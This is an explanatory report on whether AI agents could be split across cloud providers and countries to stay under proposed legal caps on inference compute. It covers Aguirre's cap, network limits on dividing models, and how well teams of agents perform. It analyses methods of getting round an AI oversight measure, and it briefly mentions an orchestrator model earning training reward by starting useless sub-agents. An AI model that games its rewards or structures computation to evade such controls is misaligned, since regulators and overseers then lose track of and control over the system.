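# Splitting AI agents across cloud providers and countries to stay under inference caps

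## What inference caps are and why splitting might defeat them

An inference cap is a legal limit on how much computation an AI system may use per second while it runs. No country appears to have adopted one, but there is at least one detailed proposal. An operator could try to get around such a cap by running parts of a single AI system with several cloud companies, or in several countries, so that each part stays under the limit. Whether this would work depends partly on engineering and partly on which computation the law adds together.

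### Training, inference and agents

Nearly every current AI system contains a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the network by repeatedly adjusting those weights until its outputs score well on some task. Inference is running the trained network to produce an answer, a piece of code or a decision.

Training and inference are both measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. A training threshold limits the total number of operations, while an inference cap limits the number per second (FLOP/s). In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) put the training of the leading models of that time at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. He also estimated, very roughly, that a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to handle text as fast as a person does. The original GPT-4 used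 about 560 trillion FLOP for each token (a word or a fragment of one), so keeping up with human thought, at around seven tokens a second, would take a few times 10^15 FLOP/s. More efficient models had already cut that about tenfold when he wrote.

Chips perform more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so a FLOP/s figure is ambiguous unless it specifies the length of the numbers. Aguirre standardizes on 16-bit numbers. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100, a common Nvidia chip, performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

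An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and acting on the results. It often consists of several running copies, or instances, of one or more models. An orchestrator, which may be a model instance or an ordinary program, assigns parts of the task to sub-agents and combines their results. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for AI agents, treats this as a problem for courts because AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, which makes it hard to establish which of them caused a harm.

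Many operators rent their chips from companies called compute providers, which range from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure to small specialists. Splitting means running parts of one coordinated agent with separate providers or in separate countries. A share is the part that runs with one provider.

### Why anyone would limit the rate

The idea of an inference cap goes back at least to Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), which called for "a bound on how fast" a neural network runs as well as a limit on its training. He worried that even without better models, superhuman AI would probably result from running many copies of an already capable system in parallel at high speed, with the copies sharing what they learn far more efficiently than people can. In an example from the 2025 essay, a chief executive whose whole company works at a hundred times the executive's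 own speed would not stay in charge for long.

A limit on FLOP/s restricts the number and speed of model copies together, since an operator can use the computation for either. If one copy running at human speed needs 10^16 FLOP/s, a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s allows 10,000 such copies, or 100 copies that each run a hundred times faster than a person. Models that reason at length before they answer can need far more computation. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question in ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching that human pace would take about 10^20 FLOP/s, so a single copy would use up the whole limit. The same cap can therefore allow anything from one human-speed copy to 10,000, depending on how much computation the model uses for each step of thought.

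A second motive for capping inference has less to do with speed. Existing AI laws single out dangerous models by their training compute, and extra inference can make up for missing training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when its inference is scaled up ten-thousandfold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, counts this among the known ways for a developer to stay under a training threshold. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also notes that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it, and that getting past such plateaus takes substantial research. Still, a regulator who monitors only training will miss some of the systems that the thresholds were meant to catch.

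### Aguirre's cap

The main detailed proposal for inference caps is in the chapter *How to not build AGI* of Aguirre's 2025 essay. Aguirre asks every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems to impose two hard limits: 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any AI output, including training, and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a system computes its outputs. Both numbers are starting points that governments could adjust. Reporting would begin at 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, first with good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually with cryptographic proof attached to each output. A system above either cap would fall into the top risk tier, where Aguirre would prohibit training and use until an international agreement raised the limit.

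He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100 chips, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s costing some $5 million in total. (The B200 figure seems to assume lower-precision numbers, so the two are not strictly comparable.) The cap is a hundred times higher, and few operators would come near it today. Reaching it would take roughly 100,000 H100s, or half a billion dollars' worth of B200s at his prices, all working for one AI system.

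That could change, because the cap would probably have to fall. Aguirre concedes that hardware keeps getting cheaper and algorithms more efficient. He cites a finding that, in image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance shrank by a factor of 2.5 each year, and he accepts that a computation limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. At that pace, a cap meant to hold capability steady would drop by a factor of about 100 in five years, from 10^20 to 10^18 FLOP/s. As the cap fell, the amounts of rented computing that an evader would have to combine would become more ordinary.

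### What counts toward the limit

Any such cap needs a rule for what counts as part of "the system". Aguirre's rule, in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, works backwards from an output, so it doesn't depend on where one agent ends and another begins.

The compute causal graph of an AI model's output is the set of all digital computations whose results, had they been different, could have changed that output. Any earlier computation that had a physical path to affect the output is included unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference. If an input came from another AI model, the graph also includes the computation behind that input, and so on back until a human has made a significant change to the input. The Output Compute is the total computation in the graph. The Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce the next output in a series, divided by the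 time between the two outputs.

Suppose an agent writes a market analysis and issues an updated version every 100 seconds. Instance A reads company filings, instance B reads the news, and instance C turns their notes into the analysis. Each runs on a different cloud provider.

| Instance | Computation per update (FLOP) | Rate on its own (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| A, filings | 6 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^19 |
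| B, news | 5 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 |
| C, combining | 1 × 10^21 | 1 × 10^19 |
| Whole agent | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^20 |

C's computation counts because a different result in C would have changed the updated analysis. A's and B's computations count too, because C worked from their notes, so different results there could also have changed the analysis. People wrote the filings and the news stories, so the count goes back no further. The Output Compute also includes the training of the three models, but that training was already included at the previous update, so it cancels out of the difference between the two. The difference is 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in 100 seconds, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. This puts the agent a fifth over the cap, although no single instance comes near it.

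This calculation doesn't depend on the provider, building or country. The sum stays the same if A moves to another cloud or if all three instances run in one data center. Splitting therefore has no legal effect under Aguirre's definition. An operator who splits the agent and keeps it running at this pace is still breaking the rule and has to hide the violation.

The definition has gaps. If an analyst substantially rewrites the notes from A and B before C sees them, both instances are excluded from the graph and only C's 10^19 FLOP/s counts. That fits the purpose of the cap, since a person who does this rewriting slows the whole system to human speed. A person who just clicks "approve" on each note does not slow it much, and the appendixes don't define what makes a change significant. The appendixes also set no fixed time window. An agent that computes heavily for an hour and then idles for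 a day before its next output would show a low average, so a statute would have to specify a period.

A more serious difficulty is that hardly anyone could calculate the total. The operator of the market agent knows what A, B and C are for and how they connect, but each provider knows only that a customer is using a certain number of its chips. For a single network that runs steadily, the appendixes suggest a shortcut, which is to use the total speed of the cluster doing the inference. A regulator who applied this to each cluster in the example would record three separate, lawful systems. The hardware check that Aguirre proposes, a remote "governor" that must keep granting permission to compute, also applies to clusters, so his verification method is narrower than his definition.

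### Caps that count per provider

A legislature could avoid the difficulty by having each provider, or each data center, count only what runs on its own machines. Every provider has meters and could apply this rule without asking anyone else. But unless the law also had an aggregation rule, saying which pieces to add together before applying the limit, the split market agent would comply. Its operator could openly hold three accounts at 6, 5 and 1 × 10^19 FLOP/s, since each is below the limit.

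Past rules and proposals lean towards this simpler kind of count. The closest precedent is *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden's order on AI. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, the order placed reporting duties on single data centers with very fast internal networks and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Aguirre uses the same number, but applies it to an output rather than a data center. The order set a reporting requirement, not a cap, and Fenwick was already warning that advances in distributed training might let developers build frontier models without triggering it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies track when a customer's spending on inference passes a threshold tied to the model's training compute, but expects distributed computing to make such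 schemes less effective than today's oversight of training. The problem is even clearer with caps on individual chips or devices. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) observes that a developer could divide one large training run into many small ones that each stay under the cap, and calls this task splitting.

Each provider can administer a per-provider cap on its own, but an operator can lawfully avoid the cap by splitting an agent across providers. A cap on the whole agent makes the same split illegal, though enforcing it requires information that no single provider has.

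### No cap in force

As of December 2026, no inference cap seems to be in force anywhere. The best evidence is Ansari's September comparison of the main compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training, Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for models at 10^26 before it was revoked, and Britain has a non-statutory code with comparable benchmarks. None of them imposes duties based on inference. The comparison omits China, so the conclusion is less certain there. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of US legislation last updated in August, shows only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips, described in Haslam's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (2026), governs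 who may use the chips remotely, not how fast an AI system may run.

It is also not clear that a cap is coming. Most recent proposals for slowing AI development would leave inference alone or increase it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict the scale of training and some research while preserving access to current AI applications. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests requiring AI companies to devote a minimum share of their computing, for example 70%, to inference for outside customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would cap the share that goes into making models more capable, and they model the effect of a 15% limit. Even the legal "speed limit" proposed by Anthropic's chief executive,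 Dario Amodei, is a limit on AI building the next AI, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI*. These proposals treat serving customers as the comparatively harmless use of chips, whereas Aguirre is worried about the running system itself.

### The argument in four premises

With no cap to observe, the evidence on splitting has to come from neighboring fields such as distributed computing and banking, where regulators have long dealt with structuring, the practice of breaking an activity into pieces to stay under a legal threshold. The case that splitting would defeat an inference cap rests on four premises:

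1. An operator can divide an agent among several providers without losing much of its speed or ability.
2. Enough providers will sell shares that stay below the threshold.
3. Nobody matches the shares and discovers that they belong to one agent.
4. Some countries have no cap.

An evader does not always need all four. A divisible agent and enough sellers are enough to get around a per-provider cap, because each share is within the cap and there is no violation to discover. If the cap applies to the whole agent, the evader also needs the shares to go unlinked for as long as the agent runs.

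The premises can also be partly true. The cap is meant to keep AI systems slow enough for people to follow, so if splitting an agent halves its speed, the cap partly achieves its purpose even when an operator evades it.

An operator that finds enough chips in a country without a cap could move the whole agent there instead of splitting it. Aguirre accepts that people can generally get around a local prohibition by changing location. Splitting across borders becomes attractive when the uncapped countries have some chips but not enough for the whole agent, or when part of the agent has to stay near customers or data in a country with a cap. In the second case, the causal graph of the output still includes the computation abroad. But Aguirre places the duty on "jurisdictions hosting AI systems", and it is not clear which jurisdiction hosts an agent whose parts run in three countries.

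## Where an agent's computation can be divided

An operator can spread an agent over distant sites with almost no loss of speed if the parts exchange only text. Splitting a single running model is much harder, and some ways of doing it are unworkable over long distances. The difficulty depends on what data the parts must exchange, how often, and how long each part waits for it.

Both the bandwidth and the delay of a network link matter here. Bandwidth is how much data the link carries per second, and an operator can usually buy more. Delay is the time even a tiny message takes to arrive, and money helps less with it because no signal can travel faster than light. *DeServe* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a delay of 58.4 ms between Google Cloud machines in the eastern and western United States. The calculations below use a round trip of 60 ms, or 30 ms in each direction.

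### An example model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. The example model has the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with about 70 billion weights that anyone can download. It has 80 layers, and between layers it represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers (the model's hidden size). At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the list takes up about 16 KB.

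Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the model stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token in each layer. This store is the KV cache. In the example, each layer stores eight key-value pairs (one per KV head) for each token, with 128 numbers in each key and each value.

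The model can't start writing a token until it has finished the previous one, so any delay inside this loop recurs with every token.

| Where the cut falls | What crosses it | How often | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside every layer | Partial results, 16 KB each | 160 times per token | Nearly 10 seconds per token |
| Between two layers | One token's numbers, 16 KB | Once per token | At most 17 tokens a second for one text |
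| Between reading the prompt and writing the answer | The KV cache, 33 GB for 100,000 tokens | Once per prompt | 26 seconds of waiting at 10 Gbit/s |
| Between model instances | Text, about 4 KB for 1,000 tokens | Once per message | About 30 ms per message |

### Inside a layer

In tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of every layer. Each chip computes a partial result from its slice, and the chips must then add their partial results together, in a step called an all-reduce, before any of them can continue. A transformer needs two all-reduces per layer, one after each block (*Ladder-residual*, 2025), which makes 160 per token in the example.

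The wait for each all-reduce depends on how the chips are connected. For a ring of R members, *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the delay as 2(R − 1) times the delay of one link. With two sites and a link delay of 30 ms, each all-reduce waits 60 ms, or one full round trip. The 160 all-reduces for each token would then take 9.6 seconds, and a 500-token answer would take 80 minutes. If the two sites instead sent each other their partial results at the same time, the wait would halve to 4.8 seconds per token, which is still too slow for most uses.

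More bandwidth would not help, because nearly all of the 9.6 seconds is travel time. All 160 exchanges together come to about 2.6 MB in each direction, which a 10 Gbit/s link carries in roughly 2 ms. Generating many texts in parallel would keep the chips busier, but each text would still grow by only one token every 10 seconds.

All-reduces are slow even over a few centimeters. *Ladder-residual* found that they can account for 38% of the time a 70-billion-weight model takes on eight chips joined by NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips in one server. It considers tensor parallelism practically infeasible beyond a single server. In an experiment in *SiFAR* (2026), skipping the all-reduces made a small Llama model 43% faster on eight chips, though its outputs were wrong. One reason all-reduces take so long, according to *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM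 Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026), is that every chip stalls until the exchange is complete.

Wu and colleagues tried to run Llama 3 70B across two US regions with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, but vLLM stopped with an error when they selected tensor parallelism. They suspect that network delay or insufficient bandwidth caused the error.

Many newer models have layers that contain many specialized sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Placing the experts at different sites would run into the same problem, because the model routes each token to experts again in layer after layer.

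### Between layers

Pipeline parallelism keeps each layer whole and gives each site a consecutive run of layers. Suppose site A holds layers 1 to 40 and site B holds layers 41 to 80. For each token, A sends B the 16 KB list of numbers that layer 40 outputs. B runs the remaining layers, picks the next token and sends that token back to A. Each token needs a 0.06-second round trip, so a single text can't grow faster than about 17 tokens a second, even if computation took no time. The data flow is only about 2 Mbit/s, which a home internet connection can handle.

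Each additional site adds network delay to every token. With three sites, each 30 ms from the next, a token takes at least 90 ms, which lowers the maximum speed to about 11 tokens a second.

The best-known system of this kind is Petals, which lets volunteers run large models together over the internet. In the original design, described in *Petals* (2022), the user's computer finds a chain of servers that together hold all the model's layers. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues measured its speed under controlled conditions. Llama 2 70B, which has the same dimensions as the example model, produced 2.29 tokens a second on three modest servers when the round trip took under 5 ms, and 1.57 when it took 100 ms. The difference of 0.2 seconds per token matches four one-way trips of 50 ms, from the user to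 the first server, through the other two, and back. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s made no difference for short texts.

Delay slowed BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, more when it was split across more servers. The same increase in delay reduced its speed by about a quarter on three servers (from 1.66 to 1.23 tokens a second) but by more than half on twelve (from 1.24 to 0.57). On 14 real servers spread over Europe and North America, BLOOM ran at 0.83 tokens a second.

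Those figures are due in large part to old hardware. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, divided a much smaller model, Mistral 7B, between a local chip and a cloud chip 80 to 85 ms away. The model generated about 8 to 11 tokens a second, compared with the maximum of 12.5 that an 80 ms round trip would allow. With a small model on a fast chip, network delay almost entirely determines the speed. Geographic distance doesn't reliably predict that delay. Cunningham rented chips in Texas from two providers and measured round trips of 80 to 100 ms with one and 200 to 400 ms with the other, which routed its traffic through Virginia.

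#### Many slow texts at once

The limit of 17 tokens a second applies to each text separately. While one text's numbers are in transit, a site can work on another text. Chips also process texts efficiently in batches. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, one step took 66.6 ms for a single text and 89.1 ms for a batch of 128.

DeServe, Wu and colleagues' system, keeps enough batches in circulation to fill the waiting time and moves the KV caches of waiting texts from the chips' scarce memory into the servers' ordinary memory. When the machines were on opposite sides of the United States instead of in one place, total output fell from 89 to 37 tokens a second with vLLM's standard pipeline, but only from 445 to 434 with all of DeServe's optimizations. With the same optimizations, output was 443 tokens a second in a simulation with 256 ms of delay.

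An inference cap limits both the number of model copies and their speed, whereas splitting a model between layers limits only the speed. At 17 tokens a second, a split copy would still run at more than twice the pace that Aguirre equates with human thought. It could not think a hundred times faster than a person, which would require about 700 tokens a second.

Poor connections slow inference more. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) extended Petals into BloomBee. They first ran Petals with a 30-billion-weight model on three machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Sending data between the sites took 57% of the time, compared with 18% inside a data center. On emulated 20 Mbit/s links, BloomBee reached 67 tokens a second for 32 texts processed together, or about two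 per text. That was 1.76 times Petals' speed, but the team recommends such systems for jobs where nobody is waiting for the answer, such as processing large sets of documents.

Companies have used the method with large models too. Prime Intellect, which builds software for pooling scattered chips, chose pipeline parallelism for internet links with about 100 ms of delay because it requires little communication (Prime Intellect, *Planetary-Scale Inference*, 2025). Two months later the company launched a public run of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese model with hundreds of billions of weights. According to the company's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), anyone could contribute machines, from consumer graphics cards to large clusters, and each device stored only its own stage of the model.

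Engineers who have a choice still keep the layers of one copy of a model close together. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a scheduler for chips in scattered locations that places each copy's layers within a single region, because sending data between stages can take far longer than running the stages. They tested it with Qwen3-32B on seven consumer graphics cards in separate data centers, with an average network delay of about 10 ms between them. In the test with the largest gain, the scheduler handled 0.40 requests a second, compared with 0.11 for an earlier system.

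#### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding avoids the need for a round trip for every token. A small, fast draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025) applies this to models divided over a network, whose parts then communicate once per group of accepted tokens. On a programming test with an 8-billion-weight model, the average group had 5.9 tokens. At that rate, the ceiling in the example would rise from 17 to almost 100 tokens a second.

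That figure is probably optimistic for general use. Cunningham's simpler guessing method, which had no draft model, averaged only 1.2 to 1.3 accepted tokens per exchange, which would raise the ceiling to 20 or 22. Wrong guesses also use bandwidth. In Chen and colleagues' tests with batches of texts, BloomBee did best without speculation on every emulated link of 500 Mbit/s or less.

An operator could also put the draft model at one site and the whole large model at another. *WANSpec* (2026) does a version of this to use spare chips in other regions. However, *Speculation at a Distance* (Lyu, Irukulapati and Champati, 2026) shows that a server with room for both models answers faster if it runs both itself. The more basic problem for someone trying to get under a cap is that the draft model is small, so moving it elsewhere takes little computation off the large model's site.

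### Between reading and writing

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt in one pass and fills the KV cache. In decode, it then writes the answer token by token. *NetKV* (2026) explains that operators separate the phases because prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, decode mostly waits for data from memory, and the two interfere with each other on the same chip. The systems DistServe, Splitwise and Mooncake introduced the separation, which is now standard in large-scale serving.

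The KV cache has to cross this cut. In the example, each token needs a key and a value (2) for 8 heads of 128 numbers in 80 layers, at 2 bytes per number:

2 × 8 × 128 × 80 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token.

This agrees with the 1.25 GB that Wu and colleagues give for 4,096 tokens with Llama 3 70B. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, which is ordinary for an agent working through many documents or a large program, produces about 33 GB. Moving that takes 26 seconds over a 10 Gbit/s link and 2.6 seconds over a 100 Gbit/s link. The transfer happens once and not with every token, so the 60 ms round trip hardly matters and the constraint is bandwidth.

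*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips running the model MiniMax-M2.5. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, the server produced KV cache at about 60 Gbit/s. At that rate, a cluster of 512 H200 chips would need 3.8 Tbit/s of outgoing bandwidth.

Transferring the cache can be slow even inside a data center. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) found that moving the cache typically took 1.1 times as long as prefill in one application from a production record published by Alibaba. The problem is worse for agents because, when a tool returns a short result, prefill covers only the new tokens, but the system often sends the cache for the entire context to a different decode machine.

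#### Making the cache smaller

Three developments are making this cut easier. The most important is the hybrid model, in which only some layers keep keys and values for every token, while the others keep a summary of fixed size. Moonshot's internal hybrid model has a trillion weights, but its cache for 128,000 tokens is only about 2.4 GB. A 10 Gbit/s link could move that in 2 seconds, while prefill takes 7.4 seconds on eight H200s.

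*Prefill-as-a-Service* uses this model to estimate the performance of two separate clusters joined by a 100 Gbit/s link. One has 32 H200s to read long prompts, and the other has 64 weaker H20s to read short prompts and write all the responses. The link would carry 13 Gbit/s on average, and the pair would handle 54% more requests than a single cluster of 96 H20s. Most of that gain comes from the better chips, since it shrinks to about 15% at equal cost. The estimates come from a mathematical model fed with measured speeds, not from live traffic. They also depend on sending the H200s only prompts with more than about 19,400 unread tokens, roughly half of all requests.

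Another option is to compress the cache before moving it. *AnchorKV* (2026) shrinks the cache by a factor of 20 but slows prefill. In the example, this would reduce the cache from 33 GB to 1.6 GB and the wait from 26 seconds to 1.3.

The receiving site can also recompute part of the cache instead of waiting for it. *ReKV* (Dong, 2026) combines this with a compressed transfer. For prompts of 8,000 tokens, the handover between servers was 2.4 to 3.7 times as fast as sending the full cache. The best mix of sending and recomputing depended on prompt length and link speed.

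Recomputing the cache at the second site is often a practical alternative to sending it. The text of a 100,000-token prompt is only about 400 KB. For the example model, reading it takes very roughly 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP, about half for multiplying by the weights and half for relating the tokens to one another. A server with eight H100s working at half their peak speed would finish in about 7 seconds. Over a 10 Gbit/s link, sending the text and reading it again is almost four times as fast as sending the uncompressed cache. But the second site then both reads the prompt and writes the answer, so the two phases are no longer divided. *KVCompass* (2026), a system for serving models from several countries, similarly takes stored caches into account when it picks a machine, and sends the request there instead of moving the cache.

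### Between model instances

The division that needs the least communication is between complete model instances, where one instance writes a message in ordinary text and another reads it as part of its prompt. A 1,000-token message is about 4 KB and arrives in little more than 30 ms. Writing it at 50 tokens a second takes 20 seconds, so a network round trip of about 60 ms adds 0.3%. If an orchestrator and a sub-agent exchanged 100 such messages and replies during a task, network delays would add about 6 seconds in total.

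Each instance keeps its own KV cache, but instances at the same site can share the cached result of processing background material, so each site has to process the material once. If five sites need the same 100,000-token briefing, the agent processes it five times, regardless of how many instances each site runs. Each pass takes only 7 seconds of one server's time.

Running copies of a model in different places is already common. Tong and colleagues note that copies working on different requests don't have to communicate while they answer. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) describes a system called SkyServe that spreads copies of a model over several regions and cloud companies, so that the service keeps running when one of them withdraws cheap spare capacity. According to the same paper, clouds charge extra for data that leaves a region or goes to another provider. These charges can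 become a dominant expense for systems that move a lot of data, but not for a few kilobytes of text.

An agent near Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would have many places where its computation could be divided. At the 560 trillion FLOP per token that he gives for the original GPT-4, the cap allows about 180,000 tokens a second. For the example model, which needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token with a short prompt, it allows about 700 million. No model generates a single text nearly that fast, because each token has to wait for the one before. A system that uses this much computation must be working on thousands of texts at once, and an operator can send different texts to different providers. Whether the network allows this is a separate question from how good the combined result is when the instances share only text.

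### What each provider has to supply

Exchanging text between unrelated providers is clearly practical. Each site needs a complete copy of a model or access to one, though not necessarily the same model. At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 GB, too much for one 80 GB chip. Wu and colleagues count either two H100s or eight consumer RTX 4090 cards as enough. Moonshot runs each copy of its trillion-weight model on eight chips. Eight H100s perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than a ten-thousandth of Aguirre's cap, so needing a full copy at each site does not stop an operator from making each site's share of the computation very small.

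The operator also needs permission to run the model there. This is simple if the operator owns the model or the weights are downloadable. Otherwise, it depends on what the developer offers. If an operator opens accounts for several sub-agents with one developer, and that developer runs them all on the same cloud, the operator hasn't split the agent.

Petals and Prime Intellect have shown that a model can also be split between layers across unrelated machines. Each site needs only the weights and KV cache for its own layers, and the weights for half of the example model take about 70 GB. But the operator has to control the serving software at every site, and a failure at one site interrupts every text passing through it unless another machine takes over. Splitting between layers makes sense for bulk work when no single site can hold the whole model. An operator that can get complete copies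 has little reason to do it, because each text is processed more slowly.

Separating prefill from decode is more demanding. Both sites need all the weights and compatible software that can export and import the cache, and the link between them has to be fast and steady. *Prefill-as-a-Service* assumes private network connections or dedicated lines between clusters that one scheduler manages. Hybrid models and compression make this arrangement conceivable between two cloud companies, but sites that already hold complete copies of the model can exchange text far more easily.

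Delay would therefore hinder an evader only if the cap fell to roughly the scale of a single model copy. At a cap of 10^16 FLOP/s, for example, one well-used server would reach the limit, and an operator who wanted a faster copy would have to split the model itself. At 10^20 FLOP/s, or even at the 10^18 FLOP/s to which the cap might fall in five years, the operator can keep every copy whole and divide the agent among the copies.

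## What a divided agent gains and loses

If the parts of a split agent exchange only text, they work as a team of models, each running at ordinary speed. Whether the team does better than one model depends mostly on how much of the task its members can do at the same time.

### Orchestrators and sub-agents

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using more computation when running a model. Sequential scaling lengthens a single chain of reasoning, while parallel scaling runs several attempts at the same time. Splitting an agent between model instances helps only with parallel scaling.

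Coding products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code let a main agent, the orchestrator, start its own sub-agents. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* describes a model that can start up to 100 sub-agents and make 1,500 tool calls (searches, file edits and similar actions) in one task. The next version, released in April 2026, raised those numbers to 300 and 4,000, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. The orchestrator takes only about 15 steps. Each sub-agent keeps its own working notes and reports only its main conclusions, so little text has to travel between them. Moonshot released both models openly, so other operators can run such swarms.

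Models don't necessarily divide work well without training. Moonshot describes a failure called serial collapse, in which the orchestrator could use many sub-agents but defaults to using one. To counter this, Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator, early in training, for starting sub-agents. It also rewarded finished subtasks, because otherwise the orchestrator could earn the first reward by starting sub-agents with nothing useful to do.

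Some teams have no orchestrator. Their members may post notes to a shared forum, or each may attempt the whole task alone, after which a scoring program picks the best result.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose one agent needs 10 hours to write a report, spending 8 hours reading sources and 2 hours planning and writing. If only the reading can be divided among agents, four agents would finish in 2 + 8/4 = 4 hours, 2.5 times as fast as one. A hundred agents would need 2.08 hours, 4.8 times as fast. The planning and writing would still take 2 hours however many agents were added, so the team could never be more than five times as fast as one agent.

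Amdahl's law states this for any task. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on n agents, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

and the limit for very large n is 1 / (1 − p). In the example, p is 0.8 and the limit is 5.

Real teams also lose effort to coordination. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) represents this by multiplying n by an efficiency factor below one. At 50% efficiency, ten agents do the work of five, and the report takes 3.6 hours instead of 2.8. The maximum speedup is still fivefold, as long as coordination doesn't add to the orchestrator's own work. If reading the sub-agents' findings takes the orchestrator an extra hour, the minimum time rises to 3 hours and the maximum speedup falls to 3.3.

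*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 small programming jobs, and the researchers varied how many of them depended on earlier ones. When nearly all the jobs were independent, teams with assigned jobs worked about 2.2 times as fast as one agent, which was below Amdahl's limit. When most jobs depended on one another, the teams used 5.8 times as many tokens on average and were only 1.13 times as fast.

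Web research falls in between. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured delay as the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each batch. If the orchestrator takes 20 steps and three sub-agents working in one batch take 30, 40 and 90, the total work is 180 steps but the delay is 110, a speedup of 1.6. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the five models they tested had speedups of 1.4 to 1.7 by this measure. For wide searches that gather many separate items, Moonshot reports speedups of 3 to 4.5 over a single agent reaching the same result. With 100 sub-agents, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 4.5 when about 79% of the work is parallel.

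### What teams do to the quality of the result

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest controlled comparison. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with teams of up to four agents. Teams and single agents had equal computing budgets. The last column below gives the range of scores across four team designs, relative to the single agent's score.

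| Task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The financial questions were easy to divide because one sub-agent could read the news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could study its operations. In one Minecraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the stone and crafted a wall in three steps. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. Averaged over all tasks and designs, using a team made almost no difference (−0.3%).

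Comparing a team of agents with a single agent on an equal computing budget is the right test for someone who pays for computing and wants the best value. An operator who splits an agent to get around a cap is trying to increase the budget, so even a wasteful team may be worthwhile. The relevant measure for that operator is how much the second or third provider's share adds.

### Work that divides well

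Search is one of the tasks better suited to dividing an agent. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the three largest models answered 6 to 9 percentage points more BrowseComp questions correctly with sub-agents than without, under the same budget. The smallest model, Ling-3-Flash, scored a point lower with sub-agents. After the researchers trained it to delegate, sub-agents added 7 points.

Agents that search separately tend to find the same things. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) compared the documents that 20 independent runs of one model retrieved. The documents overlapped so much that the 20 runs were equivalent to about 4.6 runs with no overlap. Dividing the search among providers would not remove this duplication unless the agents also divided the topics.

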